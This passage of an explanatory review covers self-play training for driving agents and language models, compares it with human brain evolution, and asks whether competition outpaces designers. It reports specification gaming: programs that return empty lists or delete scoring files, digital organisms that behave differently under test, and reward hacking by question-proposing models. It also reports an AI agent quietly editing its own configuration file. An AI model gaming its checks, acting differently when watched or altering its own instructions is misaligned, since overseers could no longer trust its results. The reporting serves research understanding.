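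It is also unclear how much the other learners contribute. The self-play version of *DriveZero* (2026) controls up to ten other vehicles with the same policy as the main car. On average it did about as well as a version that trained one car among recorded and rule-based traffic, with no consistent advantage.

Drivers that learn only from one another may also adopt conventions that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore adds a reward for driving like a model of human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines 20 billion steps of self-play (about 63 years of driving) with as little as 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Learning from camera images is a further difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a policy by self-play with access to exact positions, then uses it to teach a second policy that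 sees only images. The second policy passed a set score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a policy trained by self-play directly from images.

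## Self-play with language models

A program can learn Go from its own games alone because the rules determine who won, but language has no such rule. If two copies of a language model write rival essays on the fall of the Roman Republic, nothing in the question determines which copy won. Researchers have to add a way to judge success, such as a game with a definite winner, a program that checks answers or another model that acts as judge. Their choice limits what the training can teach. *SPADE* (2026) notes that rewards are also sparse, so a model may write a long text and learn only at the end whether it succeeded.

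Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of human-written text before any self-play. The phrase "zero data" in several paper titles usually means that the researchers added no further problems or answers from people.

### Word games and poker

The simplest solution is a language game with a clear result. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker who knows a target word, such as "conversation", talks with a defender who does not. The attacker tries to get the defender to say the word in passing, but must not say it first. The defender wins by announcing the right word and loses by announcing a wrong one. A program can determine the result by searching the defender's messages.

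Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and Baichuan-2 with 13 billion. Neither could reliably follow the rules at first, so both began by imitating games GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played copies of itself for three rounds and learned only from the winning side of each game. The training also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities.

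The smaller model's average over eight language and reasoning tests rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation, and then to 51.7, 52.2 and 52.6 over the three rounds of self-play. The larger model's average rose from 54.2 to 55.5, and then to 56.1, 56.5 and 56.8. The gains shrank with each round, and self-play accounts for only part of them. A copy of the smaller model that imitated GPT-4 and then trained only on the instruction examples reached 51.2, half a point below the smaller model's average after one round of self-play. The larger model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

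Training on two guessing games without an adversary lowered the smaller model's score. This suggests that competition helped, although Cheng and colleagues think one of the games failed to help because it covered too few topics.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three games in which winning doesn't depend on vocabulary: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. In one hand of poker, a player holding the jack, the lowest card, faces a bet. The model writes that calling is certain to lose two chips and folding will lose one, so it folds. One set of weights plays both sides, and the winner earns 1 and the loser −1.

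Some games favour one player, such as the one who moves first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the average result for each role in each game from the player's result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

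The table gives average percentage scores on eight outside tests, mostly of mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
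| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2 points or less. Ordinary training may therefore also provide much of the benefit, such as the habit of working through a problem in writing.

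Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, which leaves little room for an arms race, so practice at careful reasoning seems a likelier cause of the gain than ever-stronger opponents. The opponent still mattered. Models trained against a fixed opponent improved at first and then levelled off, and models trained against a player that moved at random got worse.

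Liu and colleagues also report that, throughout training, the self-play model won 51 to 52 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They interpret this to mean that the challenge keeps pace with the learner. This win rate measures only relative progress, so the outside tests are better evidence of improvement.

To explain the transfer to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. Many such problems call for case analysis anyway, so the similar rates do not show that the models learned it from poker.

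### Models that set their own problems

A model can write problems for itself instead of playing a game. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

In one puzzle, the model proposed a program that keeps a running total of a list of numbers and looks for two totals that differ by a target amount. The solver received the program and its output, 1, and had to find an input that produced it. It tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, traced the program and found that it would return nothing. Several attempts later, it tried 2, −1, 1, which gives running totals of 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different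 input, but the answer counted as correct because the output matched.

The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, and if it succeeds in seven, the proposer earns 0.125. As in PAIRED, the proposer earns nothing for impossible puzzles.

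Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of researchers who had used reinforcement learning on problems provided by people. All the models in the table are 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The coding score is the average of three tests, the mathematics score is the average of six, and the overall score is the average of those two scores.

| Training | Starting version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
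|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| None | Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| 12,000 coding problems (CodeR1) | Instruction-tuned | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| 57,000 mathematics problems (ORZ) | General | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| 484,000 problems of both kinds (PRIME-Zero) | Coder | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

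Absolute Zero has the highest overall score, but the result depends on the starting version. When both started from the general version, ORZ, the best of the models trained on human problems, beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points. Training on human problems also produced the best mathematics scores. Absolute Zero's advantage is breadth. It practised only on code but gained 10.9 or 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained on human coding problems gained an average of 0.65.

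Larger models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training puzzles, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

Code can check only some kinds of problem, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's own answers as the check. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The most common answer becomes the label for training. If *p* is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the Challenger earns a reward of 1 − 2|*p* − ½| (*Learning What to Practice*, 2026). The two models take turns training, with one frozen while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026).

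Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 15 four times and 20 once. The most common answer has half the votes, so the Challenger receives the full reward of 1. If nine answers had agreed, it would have received 0.2. But if the right answer is 15, the Solver trains on the wrong answer. The reward therefore pushes the Challenger towards questions where a majority vote is least reliable.

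Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero nevertheless produced early gains, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. After three rounds, the average score on general tests rose by 3.81 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.65 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Real software offers harder problems than short puzzles, and it often comes with tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta on software projects, without giving it bug reports or telling it how to run the tests. Each round goes as follows:

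1. The model works out how to run a project's tests. It then plants a bug by removing working code or undoing an old change, and weakens the tests that would have caught the bug.
2. A program checks that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the failure.
3. The same model, now in the repair role, receives the broken project and the missing part of the tests, and edits the code.
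4. The program restores the original test files and runs them. A repair earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The bug-planting role earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the repairer always or never fixes. Any other valid bug earns it 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of successful repairs. A bug that the repairer fixes one time in eight earns 0.775, and one that it fixes half the time earns 0.1. Failed repairs can also become new bugs, which look more like programmers' mistakes than the planted ones do.

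Wei and colleagues tested the model on two collections of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) and SWE-Bench Pro (731). After self-play, it solved 10.4 percentage points more of the issues in Verified and 7.8 more in Pro than it had before. Throughout training, it also outperformed a baseline trained with the same settings on the same projects, but with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks describe every issue in ordinary language. The model had never seen a bug described that way during self-play, so its skill carried over to a different kind of task.

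This is the most favourable comparison with human tasks, but it covers only one model. Self-play may also have done better partly because it could generate any number of bugs from a project, while the baseline had a fixed set of issues.

### How much the contest adds

Self-play in which a model sets its own problems is less adversarial than Go, because the proposer does best when the solver sometimes succeeds. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty also seems to matter less than expected. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new puzzles, the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.4. Training both roles raised this to 46.8, so about four fifths of the gain did not require a proposer that learned to make puzzles harder.

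Wei and colleagues similarly found that results were almost as good when they rewarded the bug-planting role only for valid bugs and ignored whether the repairer could fix them. They suggest that one noisy success rate provides little information about what made a bug hard.

A model that kept planting new bugs to repair did better than one trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. The same weights plant and repair the bugs, so the bugs change as the model learns to repair, even without any reward for difficulty. In this kind of training, new problems of roughly the right difficulty seem to matter more than an opponent trained to win.

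### Gains that flatten or reverse

R-Zero shows most clearly how such training can go wrong. *R-Diverse* (2026) reran it for five rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. *R-Diverse* attributes the fall to questions that were less varied than they seemed. Questions in one batch may differ from each other but repeat those of earlier rounds, and differently worded questions may exercise the same skill.

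The first fault arises because R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing the wording of questions only within the current batch. Old questions can therefore return without penalty, much as old types return in a cycling population. *R-Diverse* also penalizes questions that resemble those from earlier rounds, and it compares questions by the skills they require. With these changes, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. The improvement was smaller on a wider set of tests, probably because all the questions were mathematical.

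These figures come from a paper that promotes a rival method, but other researchers saw the same stagnation. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer's questions lose useful variety early in training, around when the solver stops improving. Standard measures of variety, which are based on wording, don't detect this loss. The paper suggests the cause is that nothing verifies a question the way a game's rules verify a move.

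A proposer can also learn to earn its reward without teaching anything. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this kind of reward hacking. Under R-Zero's formula, for example, an ambiguous question could split the Solver's answers as much as a difficult one. The paper also cites a study of self-improving models in which accuracy rose while the models' answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar problems.

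Training curves are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, reports that the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time the challenger supplies new questions, and attributes the drops to harder questions. Unclear questions or wrong labels would have the same effect.

Variety can collapse even when code provides a reliable check. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It did better when told to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes. People fixed the problem by describing what a good bug looks like, which self-play is supposed to make unnecessary.

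### What people still supply

People designed the contest in all of these methods. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of puzzle, and the general model's score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when they kept only the kind that asks for a program's output. Wei and colleagues relied on software that people had written over many years. They argue that self-play without outside material cannot teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. Someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language, but not what large software projects contain. PasoDoble, a method described in *SPADE*, draws its problems from a body of text and kept improving after R-Zero levelled off, which supports their argument.

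Several 2026 methods add other outside checks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model describes an optimisation problem in words and also writes it as equations and code. In its other role, it sees only the words and has to reconstruct the equations and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong systems trained on prepared questions and answers.

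Questions without checkable answers remain the hardest case. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge that trains along with the Challenger and Solver. A judge that learns can keep up with the other roles, but it may also drift with them. *G-Zero* (2026) uses no verifier. A Proposer looks for the model's blind spots and supplies hints, and a Generator learns to answer as if it had them. *G-Zero* concludes that models can improve using only internal feedback, but R-Zero's decline is a reason to want evidence from more than a few rounds.

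Cheng, Liu, Zhao, Huang, Wei and their colleagues all used openly available models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their results don't show whether or how laboratories use self-play in their strongest models.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) comes closest to AlphaZero's blank start, since both its models begin with random weights. A generator writes programs whose output is sequences of bytes, and a learner trains to predict the next byte. The generator gets a higher reward when a sequence would push the learner further in the direction of its recent changes. The learner got steadily better at predicting natural data it had never seen as compute increased, and it could learn new tasks from examples in its input. The programs can teach it general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but they contain no facts about the world.

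## How far brain expansion and self-play training resemble each other

Baker and colleagues, who trained agents to play hide-and-seek, took evolution as their model. Citing Dawkins and Krebs, they attribute the complexity and diversity of life on Earth to coevolution and competition. They hope that self-play in simulated physical worlds could eventually teach agents an unbounded number of skills that matter to people. Leibo and colleagues apply the idea of an autocurriculum to human brains. They regard the supposed rivalry for rank within human groups as one that ran until anatomy prevented brains from growing further.

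They also think that many of the same principles apply to genetic evolution, individual learning and cultural change. For very simple learners the match is close to exact, as the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997. Suppose a learner picks option *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and earns a payoff *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. It then raises that probability by α*r*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ), where α is a small learning rate, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. Averaged over its choices, each probability changes by

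α*x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − average payoff).

The learner changes the probability of each action by the learning rate α, times the action's current probability, times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. If the learner picks A 60 per cent of the time for a payoff of 0.5, and B 40 per cent of the time for a payoff of 1, the average payoff is 0.7. The probability of A then falls by 0.12α and that of B rises by the same amount. The share of a type in a population under natural selection changes by the same rule, with fitness in place of payoff.

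This rule only makes existing options more or less common. New options in evolution come from random mutations, and selection acts on the whole individual that carries them. Gradient training estimates which direction of change in each of a network's weights would have raised the reward, then adjusts all the weights together. Both processes can do little to improve a useful behaviour until some part of it appears by chance. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much less about how new behaviour begins than about how it improves.

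The table compares brain expansion, on the assumption that rivalry drove it, with self-play.

| | Human brain expansion | Self-play training |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts | Genes that affect brain size and learning, alongside culture | Weights of a network, usually of fixed size |
| What brings success | Leaving more surviving children | Winning, plus anything else the designers score |
| Who the rivals are | Group members and perhaps neighbouring groups | Copies, past versions or specially trained opponents |
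| Speed | A threefold increase over about three million years | Hours to months |
| What preserves old solutions | Genes and culture | Weights and stored past agents |
| What growth costs | Energy, about 20 per cent of an adult's resting use | Computing, which the designers pay for |
| Where it stops | When energy, anatomy or available knowledge limits further gains | When useful new strategies run out or the designers stop training |
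| Whether the result is general | People use the same abilities for many purposes | Skills often stay in the game, but varied tasks broaden them |

A larger brain lets a person learn more, while self-play teaches skills to a network of a given size. Children have to learn their parents' hunting techniques, but a copy of an agent starts with all the original's skills. Self-play therefore looks more like people learning from rivals and passing on what they learned than like the evolution of larger brains.

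People also adapt at two speeds, slowly through genetic evolution and quickly through learning. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose estimate that competition over learned tricks could produce significant cognitive abilities in 10,000 to 20,000 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is 250,000 to 500,000 years, during which the tricks could change many times. In ordinary self-play, one training process changes both abilities and tricks at a similar pace.

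Brains and programs also face different limits. A program doesn't have to feed its network, but its progress is still not endless. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that arms races alone produce limited innovation. The argument concerns two-player games of pure conflict and relies on the spinning-top model, for which the evidence is mixed. Leibo co-wrote the paper, so it is a more cautious restatement from within the same research programme.

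### Memory as a way out of cycles

Leibo and colleagues credit humans' long cultural memory with freeing them from the cycles that competition can fall into. They describe a cumulative-culture loop:

1. As a population grows, its members compete harder for limited resources.
2. Competition gives them a reason to find new ways of getting those resources.
3. Others copy the useful innovations accurately, so the innovations spread and outlast their inventors.
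4. Better techniques support a larger population, which increases competition again.

The loop can continue until the population reaches a limit that no innovation can overcome. A larger population also loses less of its knowledge. If each expert in a craft has an even chance of dying without a pupil, a craft with one expert has a one in two chance of disappearing, while a craft with ten has a chance of about one in a thousand. Experiments in which people take turns improving paper aeroplanes or baskets support parts of this account. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups.

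A pool of past opponents also prevents forgetting, but it mainly preserves rivals that an agent must still be able to beat, while culture preserves solutions that people can copy and combine. The earlier champions that served as raw material in Digital Red Queen and the human games that AlphaStar imitated are closer counterparts to culture. Language models have the largest store of this kind because they start from human writing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that a model trained naively on its own output tends to lose the rarer cases, so repeated self-training can erode the store.

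Memory can end a cycle without leading to anything new. A player who remembers how to answer rock, paper and scissors has nothing left to learn about the game. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving techniques that use known natural phenomena, as making a better bow would, from finding new phenomena to use, as learning to use fire would. He attributes the open-endedness of human culture to finding new phenomena. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a small step of this kind, because the seekers found a use for a quirk of the simulated physics.

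Researchers also dispute whether accumulation is what sets humans apart. Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that animal cultures can also accumulate changes and pass them on accurately. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues instead that animal traditions persist but generally do not improve. Both sides describe human culture as open-ended.

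Accumulation can arise from very simple behaviour. In *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in artificial navigators who are social and memory-guided* (2022), simulated agents travel in pairs towards a goal. The experienced agent follows a remembered route, but its new partner is more likely to stray towards the goal than away from it, so the pair's route improves. The new agent then passes this route on to its next partner. Removing either the memory or the tendency to stay together weakened the effect. Machines can therefore have a basic form of cumulative culture, though in this case improvement presumably ends once the route is a straight line to the goal.

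The timing limits how much of human brain growth a feedback loop with cumulative culture can explain. Paige and Perreault (2024) compared the number of steps needed to make ancient stone tools with the number that people or other primates could manage without accumulated knowledge. The tools clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago. Brains were growing rapidly in that period, but they had begun to expand long before it.

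An earlier loop between genes and tools may have left fewer traces. In the loop that Key (2026) describes in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, individuals whose bodies suit a useful tool would leave more offspring, who would use the tool better and come to depend on it more. The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago. Some of the best early evidence for the loop comes from the anatomy of the hand, so it does little to explain why brains grew.

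### Copying and cooperation as rival explanations

In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) describe two runaway processes that could explain rapid human brain growth. One is rivalry, and the other is feedback between accumulated knowledge and brains that are better at learning it. They tested whether 280 children in Vancouver, aged about 3 to 7, more readily used social skill to compete or to learn from others.

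Each child watched two adults play a game and then took over from one of them. In the game, a proposer divides four stickers between two baskets, a responder takes one basket, and the proposer keeps the other. Some children saw that the responder always chose the basket with fewer stickers, which they could have exploited. Others saw only even splits, which revealed nothing about the responder's preferences. Children kept copying the adult's behaviour through four rounds, even though this sometimes earned them fewer stickers. Children who were better at understanding other people's minds copied fewer irrelevant actions, but they were no better at using what they had seen to win stickers.

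These results favour cultural learning over outwitting others as the early use of social intelligence. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because adults may scheme more than young children, and children in one modern city may not show what mattered to ancient humans. But if cultural learning did drive brain expansion, self-play leaves out the main process.

Leibo and colleagues also propose a self-domestication loop, which depends on cooperation. In a growing population, more people can break the rules or live off others' work. Group members act together to punish violent individuals, sometimes by killing them, so genes for aggression become rarer. People then tolerate strangers better, so better communication and eventually language can develop. Language in turn makes it easier to organise punishment and spread accurate reputations, so the group can keep adding rules and institutions.

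Both the causes and the biology of this loop are uncertain. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* notes that researchers disagree about when language and effective projectile weapons appeared, which makes it hard to test whether either reduced aggression. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* describes traits that humans share with domesticated mammals, including smaller skulls or brains, childlike faces and less aggression. Not every domesticated species has the full set, and specialists disagree about what produces it.

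It is also unclear whether institutions must keep multiplying. In some models, cooperation is stable because cheats are easy to spot, or because a bad reputation in one activity follows a person into others. Leibo and colleagues reply that monitoring often takes a lot of effort and that cheats can fake reputations too.

Self-domestication, if it happened, may have made groups more capable while shrinking individual brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see a wider pattern in which members of tightly integrated groups become simpler and more specialised, as in some castes of social insects. They suggest that a group's need to control its members may eventually limit how much novelty the group produces.

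Cooperation also matters in training. The hide-and-seek agents divided the work within their teams, and Leibo and colleagues describe other agents that learned to punish those who took too much of a shared resource. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point to a program that combined self-play methods with a language model and reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. They argue that sustained innovation appears possible only outside two-player games of pure conflict.

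### Rivals and surroundings

Researchers have asked whether rivals or the surroundings matter more, both for brains and for trained agents. For brains, Dunbar and Shultz report a path analysis, which uses correlations to compare possible chains of cause and effect. In the chain it supports, predation favours larger groups, which require more social skill, which in turn requires a larger neocortex. The larger brain then needs more food, and so better foraging. On this account, group living is a response to an ecological problem, so ecology and sociality aren't really alternatives. But path analysis alone cannot establish causes, and Dunbar himself proposed the hypothesis that this one favours.

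Training experiments can vary rivals and surroundings separately. Hide-and-seek agents reached fewer stages when the arena had no walls, and agents without rivals explored much less usefully unless researchers chose the features worth exploring. When the effect of each factor depends on the other, no fixed percentage of the result can be attributed to either. The experiments show that such an interaction is possible, so it is a reasonable hypothesis about human evolution, but they cannot show that it occurred.

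Early humans competed in a world full of materials and physical effects that nobody had yet learned to use, whereas a game offers only what its rules and simulator allow. Even in XLand, AdA's novelty levelled off.

### Why brains are more general than trained skills

Dunbar and Shultz argue that social and technical problems draw on the same mental processes, such as reasoning about causes, drawing analogies, learning from one attempt and restraining impulses. A brain that grew because of social life could then also make tools, so they describe technical skill as a beneficial by-product. They cite a comparison of orangutans, chimpanzees and humans in which performance on a social task rose steadily with the volume of the prefrontal cortex, while performance on technical tasks rose at most in a step. With only three species, it is hard to tell a steady rise from a step.

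The same argument works if fruit, mates or cultural learning drove brain growth, so the generality of human intelligence is poor evidence that an arms race produced it.

Two differences may explain why skills learned through self-play transfer less well to new tasks than human abilities do. Natural selection tested many human abilities at once, since a person who outwitted every rival but could not find food would have left few children, whereas an agent needs only the skills that help it in its game. People also inherit an ability to learn, which each generation has to use again, while an agent keeps its finished skills in its weights and may never need to learn from scratch.

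AdA is closer to the human case because it learns during play. Its success on unfamiliar tasks in XLand suggests that varied problems and a need to learn on the spot matter more than rivalry for generality.

### Inferences from brains to machines

The expansion of human brains does not show that self-play will make machines generally intelligent. Researchers have not established that rivalry was the main cause of the expansion. If it was, it increased people's capacity to learn, in a rich world where they could also build on one another's discoveries, whereas most self-play changes skills within one fixed game. The eventual limit on brain size also does not imply a similar limit for machines, because the obstacles are different.

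Brain evolution and self-play together suggest that competition can supply problems of suitable difficulty, but that these problems are more likely to lead to lasting ability if learners keep earlier solutions and the world has more for them to discover. The training experiments support this better than brain evolution does, because researchers can repeat the training with one factor removed. Human evolution adds evidence that a process without a designer can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show which factors were necessary.

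Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose combining population pressure, arms races, social relationships and cultural transmission in one artificial system, because each has had only partial success alone, but their paper does not test the combination. Any such system would differ from human evolution because people would choose its rules and rewards. We therefore cannot infer from human evolution how far competition would take the system beyond what its designers intended.

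## Whether competition teaches more than designers can specify

The last premise in the case for arms races is that nobody wrote the resulting abilities into the objective. That could mean that designers cannot list in advance the skills competition will produce, cannot measure those skills as fast as they appear, or cannot determine what the trained system will pursue. One of these claims can be true without the others. Testers might quickly find every skill the designers failed to list, and a system whose skills are all known might still use them for something its designers did not want.

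One unexpected skill shows only that the designers' specification was incomplete. Agents' abilities would outpace what designers can specify only if new skills kept appearing faster than designers could list them, test for them or correct for them.

### Skills that nobody listed

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, by researchers whose evolving programs or simulated creatures had surprised them. Because Lehman and colleagues asked only for surprises, the collection shows that such results occur in many kinds of experiment, but not how often.

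Most of the cases involve a fixed goal and no rival. Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures fought over a cube, also tried to evolve creatures to walk. He scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, and tall, stiff creatures evolved that fell over, some turning somersaults to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, had to repair a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

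Some surprises were legitimate solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking with broken legs, so they evolved the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The simulated robot even managed to walk without its feet ever touching the ground, which they had assumed was impossible, by flipping onto its back and using its elbows.

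In a few cases the surprising behavior depended on a rival. In 1997, students in an AI class entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. An evolved neural network won many games by immediately requesting a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. In another experiment, robots with blue lights looked for food and avoided poison. When some had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. Others lit up at the food but then hid the light by driving behind it.

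Thomas Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting evolved. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced an ecology of parasites, programs immune to them, and parasites that overcame the immunity. Some programs took processing time from parasites, some cooperated with identical neighbours, and others exploited the cooperators.

Of these cases, Tierra comes closest to an arms race that keeps producing behaviours that no designer specified. The opponents in the tic-tac-toe tournament did not adapt, so the evolved player exploited a fixed flaw, as GenProg did. Competition only added the opponents' code as another place to find flaws.

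In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicts that when many agents compete and train together in a rich simulated world, the reward function will not directly encourage their most intelligent behaviour. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might develop theories of the simulated physics, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to gather more. Researchers would care far more about those skills than about the food, but would find them much harder to recognise and reward.

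The hide-and-seek agents fit this prediction on a small scale, since box surfing surprised the game's developers and earned no reward in itself. But no new strategies appeared after the sixth stage, and the researchers could then describe each one, so a list kept by the designers would have been complete after several revisions.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect surprises. Lehman and colleagues point out that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. No general method can therefore list skills in advance, although good guesses about a particular system are still possible. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but evolution still surprises them. Because people tend to overestimate, after the event, how predictable a result was, a fair test of designers' foresight would ask them to write down the skills they expect before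 training starts.

### Measuring skills as they appear

A reward or a ranking records that an agent succeeded, but not which skill it used. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures improved on earlier scores almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which raised the lowest block without a jump.

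Good results can also hide a weakness. KataGo's superhuman play against ordinary opponents gave no warning of the ring attack.

Selection can also damage the fitness measure. In one project, GenProg scored programs by how well their output matched target outputs stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and the others in the population.

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates without letting them also evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then rose. The isolated test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.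 Ofria had to change the test repeatedly before it worked.

Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test resembled normal life. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs a task with probability *q* on each occasion passes the test with probability 1 − *q* and later gains the extra speed with probability *q*, so the chance of both is *q*(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is one half, in which case a quarter of such organisms pass the test and copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

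This was an arms race on a small scale between a researcher and an evolving population, and the researcher won. It also shows why testing during training is difficult. A test that determines what survives favours anything that passes it, including behaviour that appears only during the test.

Even a sound test can go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, express this with a formula for estimated risk. An observer who has seen a system's output up to time *t* has a model *M*ₜ of how it behaves. The estimated risk of a later output *A* is

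*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ],

where *h*(*A*) is the harm that the output does. The output counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a limit ε. A safety certificate fails if one output after time *t* is within the limit but a still later one exceeds it.

As written, the formula bases both estimates on what the observer knows at time *t*, so it describes a danger the observer can already foresee. A more troubling case is when the estimate for the later output is also low, but wrong. Sheth and colleagues argue that this is likely, because a system that meets the formal definition of novelty will always produce something harder to predict later. But an unpredictable output need not be harmful, and their formulas do not show that harm grows with novelty.

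They also describe a real case of late detection. OpenClaw, an AI agent, reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The agent had no rival, so the case is not evidence about competition.

Late detection is therefore well documented. Measurement would fall steadily behind only if the delays grew longer during training, and these cases include no record of whether they did.

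Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system can get only so far ahead of its observers. People can guide such a system only if they at least partly understand what it produces. If its products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer learnable and so, by definition, no longer open-ended for them. It could still be becoming more capable, so Hughes and colleagues treat keeping people informed as a minimum requirement for any such system worth building.

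### Training to win customers, votes and attention

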